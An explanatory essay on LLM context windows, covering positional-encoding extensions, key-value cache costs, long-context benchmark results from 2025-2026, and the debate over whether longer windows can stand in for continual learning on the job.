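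Their own method, YaRN, slows each hand by an amount that depends on its speed. For Llama models, it doesn't slow hands that complete more than 32 turns within the training length, slows those that complete less than one turn by the full factor, and blends the two treatments for those in between. In the example, hands that take under 128 tokens per turn keep their speed, and hands that take more than 4,096 run 32 times slower. YaRN also sharpens the attention weights a little.

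Peng and colleagues used this method to extend Llama 2's context window to 128,000 tokens with 600 more training steps, a tiny fraction of the original training. They used pieces of text 64,000 tokens long for those steps, so the new window was twice as long as anything the model had trained on. The extended models predicted long texts well, but the method also lets a developer multiply a model's nominal length for very little money, which is one reason to be wary of that number.

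In Scout, Meta went further and removed position encoding entirely from some layers, while keeping RoPE in most of the others. It calls this arrangement iRoPE. The "i" stands for "interleaved" and, Meta says, also alludes to the long-term goal of "infinite" context.

### Too little practice at long range

Even within their training length, models get little practice at connecting distant tokens. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts by counting how often each distance occurs. In a text of L tokens, L − i pairs of positions are i tokens apart. A 2,048-token text therefore has 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair that spans the whole text. If every training text filled the window, about 6% of the pairs would be 1,536 or more tokens apart. Many documents are shorter than the window, so in SlimPajama, a widely used collection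 of training text, the share is under 5%.

An and colleagues tested whether a model's effective length depends on how often it has seen tokens that far apart in training. They trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on 2,048-token sequences and the other on 4,096-token sequences. During training, they measured each model's effective length, meaning how long an input could get before the model failed to find two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer sequences reached about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. When each model reached an effective length of 1,280, it had seen that distance about 100 billion times, so how often a model had seen a distance predicted whether it could work at that distance.

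They then changed how existing models number positions, so that far-apart tokens reuse the position codes of closer ones, which training had covered well. Scores on the four-needle test rose by an average of 18 points across seven open models. The weights and the texts stayed the same, so this is good evidence for their explanation. It also fits their observation that most open models have an effective length below half their training length. Llama 3.1 70B managed 64,000 of its 128,000 tokens on RULER, a suite of synthetic tests.

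In an input of 10 million tokens, about 95% of token pairs are more than 256,000 tokens apart. Unless Meta's mid-training used longer texts than the company reported, Scout was never trained on pairs that far apart.

### The memory cost

Accepting a long input also takes a lot of memory. For each token in the window, each layer of the model stores a key, which is used to score that token's relevance to later ones, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. These keys and values make up the key-value cache, which saves the model from reprocessing the entire text for every new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the input, and each user's conversation needs its own.

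Meta said that 1.4 million tokens of context requires eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. At that rate, a single input of ten million tokens would need 57 chips, or somewhat fewer because the model's weights are stored only once. Meta had also advertised that Scout fits on one H100, which is true of the compressed model with a much shorter input.

Companies that host Scout set their own limits on context length. *The Llama 4 Herd* records that Cloudflare launched the model with 131,000 tokens, or 1.3% of the advertised window, and Amazon Bedrock with 3.5 million. It recommends treating context length as a term of each provider's service, not a fixed property of the model. Most of Scout's customers could not even submit ten million tokens.

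### Training short, serving long

In February 2026 Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about users' reports that models get worse when their contexts become long. In the interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei distinguished the context length at which a developer trains a model from the length at which it serves the model. A model trained at a short length and served at a long one may degrade. He described the result as "better than nothing, you might still offer it". His description fits Scout well, although he named no company.

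Amodei considered this an engineering problem. He thought nothing prevented longer contexts from working, as long as developers trained at longer lengths and found room for the key-value cache. Anthropic sells models with long windows, so Amodei has an interest in the answer, but the rise in effective length between 2024 and 2025 supports his view. So do An and colleagues' results, in which models became competent at a given distance after more training at that distance.

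However, training at longer lengths may weaken a model's other abilities. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained small models on the same 10 billion tokens of books and varied only the training window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. They tested the models on short questions with no supporting text. Accuracy on language understanding and general knowledge rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens and then declined. Plain text prediction was best at around 8,192. The same pattern appeared at all four model sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters.

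Uzunoglu and colleagues' explanation is that a model can lower its loss either by storing a fact in its weights or by looking it up earlier in the text. The longer the training text, the more often looking it up is enough, and the less the model stores. To test this, they further trained larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in subjects such as law and health, each accompanied by eight documents. When more of the documents were on the right subject, the models became better at answering with helpful documents, worse at answering without any, and easier to mislead with false ones. They call this "context addiction".

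Uzunoglu and colleagues' pretraining results come from very small models and a single kind of text, and they don't know what window length would be best for a large model. Leading models of 2026 combine million-token windows with strong general ability, so developers can evidently tolerate or avoid the loss in performance at scale. But the effect may not be confined to small experiments. Uzunoglu and colleagues point to two families of models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, which come in short- and long-window versions. On standard tests, the versions with windows of 128,000 and 65,000 tokens consistently did worse than those with 4,000 and 8,000.

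## What harder long-context tests found in 2025 and 2026

By early 2025 leading models found the hidden sentence in a needle-in-a-haystack test almost every time, so researchers began removing the features that made the test easy. *Needle Threading*, a November 2024 study by Jonathan Roberts, Kai Han and Samuel Albanie, was an early attempt. Its haystack was a long list of paired random codes. The model had to look up one code, use the result to look up the next, and so on to the end of the chain. Many of the 17 models could follow several chains at once without much trouble, but many also became less accurate well before the input reached the advertised context window.

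### Questions that share no words with the answer

Kamradt's question shared a phrase with his needle. NoLiMa (short for "No Literal Matching"), which Ali Modarressi and colleagues published in February 2025, removes that overlap. One of its needles reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", and the question is "Which character has been to Helsinki?" The model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki and infer that someone who lives next to it has been to the city.

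Small models do badly on these questions, and worse as the text grows. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, answered 36.7% correctly at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The paper's remedy, which adjusts how the model encodes positions to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000, still a drop of roughly half.

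Chroma pointed out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests that knowledge as well as long-context retrieval. A model with no knowledge of Kiasma, a Finnish museum, will fail questions that depend on it at any context length. That gap can't explain a decline in scores as the context grows, though, because adding irrelevant text doesn't change the model's knowledge.

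*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a test meant to separate the two abilities. In some versions, a second needle states the missing fact, and in others it contradicts what the model knows about the world. For Yuki's museum, the second needle would place Kiasma in Helsinki in the first case and somewhere else in the second. The model must also cite the sentences it relied on, which helps to show whether a correct answer came from the text. The inputs run from 10,000 to 1 million characters, or very roughly 2,500 to 250,000 tokens.

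### Distractors at a fixed difficulty

Chroma published "Context Rot" in July 2025. The company sells software that retrieves a few relevant passages for a model to read, so it gains if customers believe that long inputs work badly. But it released its code, and it kept the question and the needle the same while changing only the amount of text around them. In many other long-context tests, the task gets harder as the input gets longer, so either the difficulty or the length could have lowered the score.

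"Context Rot", a 2025 report from Chroma, tested 18 models at 8 input lengths, with the needle (the sentence containing the answer) in 11 positions. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" Chroma staff wrote eight needles for this question, some close to it in meaning and others loosely related. With short inputs, the stronger models did well on all eight. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster on the loosely related needles. The models had answered the same questions correctly in short texts, so the extra length must have caused the errors.

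In the next experiment, Chroma used a needle that closely matched the question and said that the college classmate's best tip was to write every week. The four distractors gave a college professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high school classmate, and advice from the college classmate that the writer no longer believed. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, and adding all four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and the differences widened as the input grew.

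Model families failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, much as Claude 2.1 had in 2023, while OpenAI's models more often confidently gave a wrong answer. A test that marks both replies as incorrect doesn't capture this difference, which matters a great deal to a lawyer, for example.

The needle's position made no notable difference, which conflicts with the 2023 finding that models overlook the middle of a document and with Kamradt's heat maps from the same year. Chroma rightly limits its claim to this task, since position did matter in another of its experiments. That experiment asked models to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times with one odd word among the repeats, such as a single "apples" in a long run of "apple". Models were more likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came near the beginning.

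The copying task also produced the strangest failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes output strings of meaningless syllables. At around 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B generated text about needing a break and possibly going to the beach. The output in this task grows with the input, so these failures partly reflect difficulty generating long text as well as reading it.

All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the haystack into random order than when it left the essays intact. Chroma had expected the opposite, because an out-of-place sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay. The result is still unexplained.

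The experiment closest to ordinary use drew on LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations between a user and a chatbot. Chroma gave models 306 questions in two forms, one with a chat history of about 113,000 tokens and the other with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the short version. One question was how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. Reasoning modes raised the scores on both versions but did not close the gap. In the short version the relevant parts have already been found, so the gap measures how much worse models do when they have to find those parts themselves. Chroma sells a product that does this kind of searching, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

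### Several passages that all look right

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) uses distractors that match the question as well as the answer does. For example, a user might ask for a poem about rain eight times during a long conversation, with other requests in between, and then ask the model to reproduce the sixth one. All eight poems fit the description, so the model has to keep track of their order. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use the eight-item version as their main test of long-context ability.

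The website CodingFleet compiled scores at one million tokens for several models from the first half of 2026. It includes an updated needle-in-a-haystack test, with one needle or eight, alongside MRCR:

| Model | One needle | Eight needles | MRCR, eight similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 74% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 56% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 99% | 89% | 26.3% |

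Gemini 3 Deep Think did best on both needle tests but worst on MRCR. A customer who chose it for its 99% score would have been misled about how well it handles work with many similar records, such as successive drafts of a contract.

The figures come from several sources, and *Long Context Benchmarks* warns that MRCR scores from different sources are not directly comparable, partly because OpenAI runs its models at a very high reasoning setting. Comparisons between one company's models are safer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, and Opus 4.7 scored 44 points lower with a window of the same size. CodingFleet attributes the drop to "calibration", which presumably means that Opus 4.7 was less willing to commit to an answer.

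### Questions about things the documents never mention

Businesses often want a model to answer questions from a set of documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 models with publicly downloadable weights on this task, processing 172 billion tokens in more than 4,000 runs.

Roig used templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents, so the right answer to every question was known in advance and no model could have seen the material in training. Some questions needed a fact from a single document, and others required counting, adding or comparing across many. The rest were about people or things that did not appear in any document, or about details that a document left out. The right response to these was to say that the information was missing, and Roig counted any specific answer as a fabrication.

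Of the 35 models, 26 could also take 128,000 tokens. Their median score was 10.4 points lower at that length than at 32,000. The falls ranged from 3.2 to 28.3 points. Only Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, improved, from 24.8% to 28.6%. Roig thinks this rise is probably noise, since the model did so badly at both lengths.

Eleven models could go on to 200,000 tokens. These are five of them:

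| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | Fabricated answers at 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.3% | 49.9% | 46.1% | 52.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 71.6% |

Two hundred thousand tokens is 2% of the window Meta advertised for Scout, which had already fabricated 44% of its answers to the trick questions at 32,000 tokens. GLM 4.7 lost less than any other model between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then lost 26 points between 128,000 and 200,000. Nobody could have predicted that drop from its first two scores, so extending a trend line beyond tested lengths is risky.

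A model can be good at finding facts in a text and still make up answers when the text doesn't contain them. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about nine in ten single-document questions correctly. But on questions with no answer, at their best settings, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated one 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49.5% of the time. The two would score about the same on a needle-in-a-haystack test, because the answer is always in the text.

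Roig's scores fell partly because the questions got harder. Longer inputs contained more documents, so there was more to count and add up. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B lost 32 points on questions that spanned several documents, but only 11 on questions about a single document. The 11-point drop is the better estimate of the effect of length alone.

### Learning new material from the prompt

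A model can also fail with a short input. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tests "context learning", the ability to acquire new knowledge from the prompt and apply it. Experts spent about 20 hours on each of 500 sets of material, including the legal system of a fictional country, invented programming languages and manuals for new products, and wrote 1,899 tasks to go with them. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so it could not rely on what it had learned in training.

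In one task, the model is given the software manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user urgently wants hazardous goods flown to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro rejected the command because it was not in the manual, but the alternative it wrote left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. It failed the task because it met only two of the four criteria.

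Ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, while its successor, GPT-5.2, solved 18.1%. Tasks have 16.6 criteria on average, and a model must meet all of them to solve a task. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve a typical task only about 17% of the time. The low scores are therefore compatible with answers that are mostly right, but such answers are of little use for tasks like writing a flight plan for hazardous goods, where the whole plan needs to be right.

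Window size had almost nothing to do with these failures. The average input was 10,400 tokens, which would have fitted into the window of the larger GPT-4 in 2023. Dou and colleagues found that failures by weaker models were more likely to involve ignoring relevant material, the "find" step. This happened in 66% of failures by ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 and 55% of those by GPT-5.1. Misapplying the material, the "use" step, was about equally common in every model, at 60% to 66% of failures.

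Scores also fell as inputs grew, by more than 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5 between the shortest group and the longest. This is weaker evidence about length than Chroma's, because the hardest category of task, working out laws from experimental data or reasoning inside a simulation, also had the longest inputs on average. The models solved only about 12% of those tasks. Dou and colleagues are inconsistent about the lengths, giving 65,000 tokens as the longest input in one place and a group of inputs over 120,000 tokens in another.

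### ATLAS: one profile per model

Each of these tests covers one kind of work, mostly over a limited range of lengths. In May 2026, *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan and Fudan University, combined several kinds in one framework. It argued that a long-context evaluation must separate how much text a model accepts, which operations it can perform on that text, and how each operation degrades as the text grows.

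They tested 26 models on eight abilities. Three are basic operations with fixed answers: retrieval (for which they use MRCR), aggregation of scattered facts, and reasoning in several steps. The other five are closer to real use: answering questions, learning from examples, understanding code, remembering long conversations, and a mixed category of realistic document tasks. Apart from the mixed category, they measured each ability at lengths that double from 8,000 tokens to about a million. (The code tests start at 32,000.)

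A model's score for an ability is the area under its curve of accuracy against length, divided by the range of lengths:

score = sum of (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁) / 2, divided by (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₀ to ℓₙ are the tested lengths and sᵢ is the accuracy at length ℓᵢ. Suppose a model scores 90 at every length up to 128,000 tokens, then 80 at 256,000, 60 at 512,000 and 40 at a million. Its score is 90 for the range up to 128,000 and about 64 for the range up to a million. A plain average of the eight results would be 79. The formula gives a lower figure because half of the range lies between 512,000 and a million tokens.

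The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores for basic operations, applied abilities and the mixed category, which pulls the result towards the lowest of the three. A model scoring 90, 90 and 30 would get 54, compared with 70 for an ordinary average.

| Model | Score, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Score, 8,000 to 1 million tokens | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12% |
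| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 26% |
| GLM 4.7, without reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that the rankings change with length. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads up to 128,000 tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 leads up to a million, while GPT-5.2 drops from fourth to eighth. The lead is uncertain because the margins of error are about 1.5 points either way. Most of the order still holds, and a ranking from the 128,000-token tests alone has a correlation of 0.977 with the full ranking while using about a seventh of the tokens. The longest tests matter most to people who plan to use the longest inputs.

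Across the 26 models, retrieval scores were almost unrelated to scores for understanding code at lengths up to 128,000 tokens (a correlation of 0.07), so using a retrieval test to choose a coding assistant would have been little better than picking at random. GPT-5.2 ranked third on the basic operations and twelfth on the applied ones, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked eighteenth and sixth.

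A single model's abilities also decline at different rates as the input gets longer. When the range of input lengths grew from 128,000 tokens to a million, GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47 and its question-answering score from 75 to 31, but its score for learning from examples stayed near 98. Those examples are labelled items in a sorting task, so a model can probably miss hundreds of them and still learn the pattern, whereas it fails a question if it misses the one passage the answer depends on.

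Some of the decay comes from the "accept" step, because the team's software cut out the middle of any input longer than a model's window. Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 200,000-token window, scored 66.4 at 128,000 tokens and 54.4 at 256,000, where part of the text was missing. A larger window would probably have helped.

### How much less the newest models lose

Most of the bad results above come from models that were small, old or working without a reasoning mode. Huang and colleagues found that 11 of their 15 reasoning models lost less than a quarter of their score when the range grew to a million tokens, while the models without reasoning lost between 20% and 60%. The team cautions that this is a correlation, because reasoning models also differ in training data and methods. But the gap is wide, and it fits Epoch AI's finding that turning on reasoning made a model's effective length several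 times longer.

The strongest result so far is OpenAI's. On 3 September 2026 it reported these MRCR scores, with eight similar items, for GPT-6 Astra and for the model before it:

| Input length (tokens) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long inputs, and that seems right for this kind of retrieval. The 2023 heat maps and Llama 4's scores are now outdated as evidence that models can't use a million tokens.

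Anthropic's models improved on a different task, GraphWalks, which OpenAI released in 2025. The model is given a long list of links between points in a network and must find, for example, the points that lie a certain number of steps from a starting point. According to a summary of Anthropic's own report on the website Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1.

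Even the 12 points that Mythos 5 lost may overstate the effect of length. Chroma notes that a longer GraphWalks input means a bigger network to search, so even a person with perfect recall would make more mistakes. Keeping the problem fixed and adding filler doesn't entirely isolate the effect of length, because the kind of filler also matters. In a test called Latent List, where a model works through a fixed number of operations on a list, padding the input with extra operations that cancel each other out hurt performance more than padding it with harmless print commands.

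Astra's near-perfect score has the opposite problem, since a test on which a model makes almost no mistakes can't show what the model still gets wrong. MRCR was the only long-context test in OpenAI's announcement, which listed no MRCR scores for other companies' models. It also doesn't cover what CL-bench and Roig examined, such as applying an unfamiliar manual or declining to answer when the documents don't contain the answer. Astra's gain of more than 22 points on the longest MRCR inputs came with almost no change on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many kinds of test. The same announcement listed Astra at 61.2 on that index and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9.

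## Whether a longer window could stand in for learning on the job

The best argument that window size matters for general intelligence is that models can learn from what is in the window. GPT-3 could already pick up simple tasks from its prompt. If a window could hold everything an employee reads and hears in the first six months, a model might learn the job the way the employee did, with no change to its weights. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for the ability to keep and build on new knowledge after deployment. It is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10.

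### Patel's complaint

Dwarkesh Patel described the problem in a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools that used models to tidy up automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays, and rated the models' work five out of ten. The show's human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. The models stayed at about the same level, however much Patel adjusted their instructions.

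Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes notes for the next one, who has never played either. Nobody would learn the instrument, however good the notes became.

Models did learn within a session, though. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions became good after he rewrote those paragraphs and told it what was wrong. It lost that grasp of his style when the session ended.

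Patel put the chance at 50% that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. His example was a video editor who, after six months, understands the channel, its audience and Patel's preferences. He thought that if progress stopped in 2025, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

Patel argued that people are useful mainly for this ability to build up context, and less for their raw intelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that people often count how fast someone learns a job as part of intelligence. If he is right, a system that can't learn on the job is missing part of general intelligence, and a window that fixed this would deserve some of the attention window size gets.

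### Amodei's answer

Eight months later, Dario Amodei told Patel that AI might not need to learn on the job as people do. Training already gives a model much broader knowledge than any person has. In-context learning then fits the model to its situation, which Amodei compared to human learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens, he said, "can be days of human learning". He thought training and in-context learning together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't sure.

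Amodei's best example was programming, where a model can read a company's code straight into its window, as Sholto Douglas had pointed out in 2024. Amodei said that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rarely complained that it lacked a year's experience at their company. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that this supported his point, since the model had got everything it needed from the window. They nearly agreed about code, but left open how much of the work in other jobs is written down.

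Amodei also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning itself, meaning a single model that learns on the job, within a year or two. One way to do this was to lengthen the window, which he considered an engineering problem. Patel asked when an AI editor with six months' experience would be as good as a human one, and Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds.

### How much work fits in a window

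Epoch AI made two estimates in an essay on long-context inference, which means running a trained model on very long inputs.

The first assumes that a model learns a computer job by watching the screen. At 250 tokens an image and two images a second, a million tokens last:

1,000,000 / (250 × 2) = 2,000 seconds

That is about 33 minutes. Epoch AI adds that text-heavy screens may need more tokens.

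The second assumes that text is enough. A person who reads about three research papers a day takes in 30,000 tokens. If the same person thinks for six hours at 125 words a minute, a normal speaking speed, that adds 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch AI rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, which comes to about 35 million over 12 months of 30 days.

| Window (tokens) | Screen images | Reading and thinking, as text |
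|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 35 million | 19 hours | about a year |
| 10 billion | 231 days, day and night | about 270 years |

Amodei's "days of human learning" matches the text estimate, but a video editor's work is closer to the other estimate. Google said in 2024 that a million tokens could hold an hour of video. At that rate, the recording of Patel's roughly three-hour interview with Amodei would fill three such windows, not counting anything the editor had learned about the show. A transcript would take only about 30,000 tokens, but it would not show Amodei scratching his head, which he gave as an example of something an editor might cut.

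The screen estimate is probably too high for many jobs, because a screen often stays the same for minutes and a sensible system would not store every image. The text estimate leaves out tone of voice, diagrams, and anything a person notices without putting it into words.

Epoch AI expected growth in context windows to help, since the longest had been expanding about 30-fold a year. At that pace, a window of a million tokens in mid-2025 would have reached 30 million by mid-2026, nearly enough to hold a year of text, but OpenAI and Anthropic still advertise windows of about a million.

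### The cost of remembering everything

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel argued that six months of work could not simply go into the context window, mainly because the key-value cache grows with every token a model reads. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, the cache takes 320 kilobytes per token. A year of Epoch AI's text would need about 11 terabytes for one user, or all the memory of 140 Nvidia H100 chips. Newer designs store less, and Patel did not think architecture was the fundamental obstacle.

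Training compresses information far more than the context window does. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it stores about 0.075 bits per training token. The window keeps roughly 35 million times as much about each token. Patel argued that human learning also depends on compression, since people get better at a job by keeping a few insights and forgetting most of each day's details.

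A model with unlimited memory would still have to use it well, and many models got worse as inputs grew in tests by Chroma, Roig and others. Epoch AI mentions Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models running a vending machine business sometimes "derail" and lose large sums well before their windows are full. Chatbot users run into something similar when a model keeps returning to earlier mistakes, and they start a new chat to escape it.

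Amodei had attributed such problems to training models at short context lengths and serving them at long ones. If practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, Patel asked, why would practice on office tasks prepare it to build a business from scratch?

### Notes, summaries and sleep

Few products try to keep everything in context. An agent can instead summarise old material and continue from the summary, as Claude Code does when a user types "/compact". Patel found that Claude Code would then sometimes undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary omitted the reason for it.

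Without notes, a model starts each session from nothing. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that relearns the layout of the code every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday. Notes solve that problem but create another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likens a model with notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

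Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel's first essay in a piece on the site Interconnects AI. He called continual learning, as Patel described it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that models already pick up subtle context quickly, but that nobody has put all the context of a job into a form they can read. He cited an estimate that everything he had published on the site came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing window, but admitted that he had never tried putting it in one. He expected better tools for managing context in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

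The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the argument more bluntly in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He wrote that Patel's hundred hours were nothing compared with the work that could go into such tools.

Good notes would let an agent fit much more experience into a context window. If it reduced each 100,000-token day to 1,000 tokens, a year would take 365,000. Choosing which 1% to keep is difficult, because an agent rarely knows which details will matter months later.

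Epoch AI suggested two ways to lose less information. One is "sleep-time compute", in which a model uses idle time to review recent work and connect it with what it already knows. The other is to store experience as a learned key-value cache, which can hold more than a written summary. Epoch AI also argued that windows many times larger than today's would leave room for much fuller notes. All of these approaches depend on someone recording the work.

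These replies are convincing when the lesson can be written as a rule, such as "this client wants prices without tax". They are weaker for skills like comic timing, which an editor can recognise but would struggle to write down.

### Moving lessons into the weights

The alternative is to change the model itself. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. According to Transformer, researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

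Changing the weights also takes a great deal of data. Patel gave the example of Cursor, a code editor whose Tab model learns from more than 400 million requests a day to predict which suggested edits users will accept. A single employer can't supply anything like that. A model can learn from a handful of examples in its window, but it needs more memory as examples are added. Updating the weights avoids that growth, though the model learns more slowly that way.

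Patel proposed on-policy self-distillation as a way to make what a model learns in a session last. After a long session, one copy of the model has the whole session in its window, and a second copy attempts the task without it. Training moves the second copy's predictions towards those the first would have made, so that it learns the lesson without memorising the transcript. Patel guessed that by the end of 2027 a model might work with someone for a week and then, if the person approved of the results, absorb what it had learned.

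Under this plan, the window is a short-term memory whose contents are trained into the weights, so it has to hold a week of experience instead of a career's worth. By Epoch AI's estimate for text, a week comes to 700,000 tokens, which fits in existing windows.

In September, Patel (2026) put the question to three researchers, John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. 张's Chinese account of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, reports O'Neill's warning that models start to lose general abilities after a few hundred small updates, even with self-distillation. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the weights less, but it also teaches less for the same reason. The three expected developers to go from releasing new models every few months to every week, every day and eventually every hour, at which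 point the problem would be solved.

Others think the field should abandon frozen models. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". On this view, no window is long enough, because the world is far more complex than any agent's picture of it and the agent must keep revising that picture.

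### What the 2026 tests found

Until 2026 the dispute rested mostly on anecdotes. That June, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether models improve over a series of related jobs. (It is a different benchmark from CL-bench, which tests learning from a manual.)

In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores more for using fewer, so remembering what earlier searches revealed helps. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

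A strong model might do well on such questions without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues also ran each system with its memory wiped before every question. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. These are some of the results, averaged over the six tasks:

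| What the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Long conversation, summarised as it grows (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Extracted memories, retrieved when relevant (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| The model's own notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
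| A playbook updated after each job (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| The model's own notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The table supports part of Amodei's case. Keeping the full history did at least as well as any of the more complex memory systems, and with GPT-5.4 it did much better than a notepad, as one would expect if notes lose useful detail. But the margins of error are about three to nine points, and Mem0 tied with the full history on the same model. The test also favors the full history because its tasks last only tens of jobs, and the method works only while the record fits in the window.

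Even the best system missed about three-quarters of the possible gain. It clearly learned when predicting sales and mapping radio signals, but hardly learned at all when working with epidemiological studies, playing poker or working on a codebase. The codebase result is surprising because code was Amodei's best example, but an agent that can reread the code each time may have little need to remember it. Agents also persisted in early mistakes after feedback had exposed them, which a longer window would not fix. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights.

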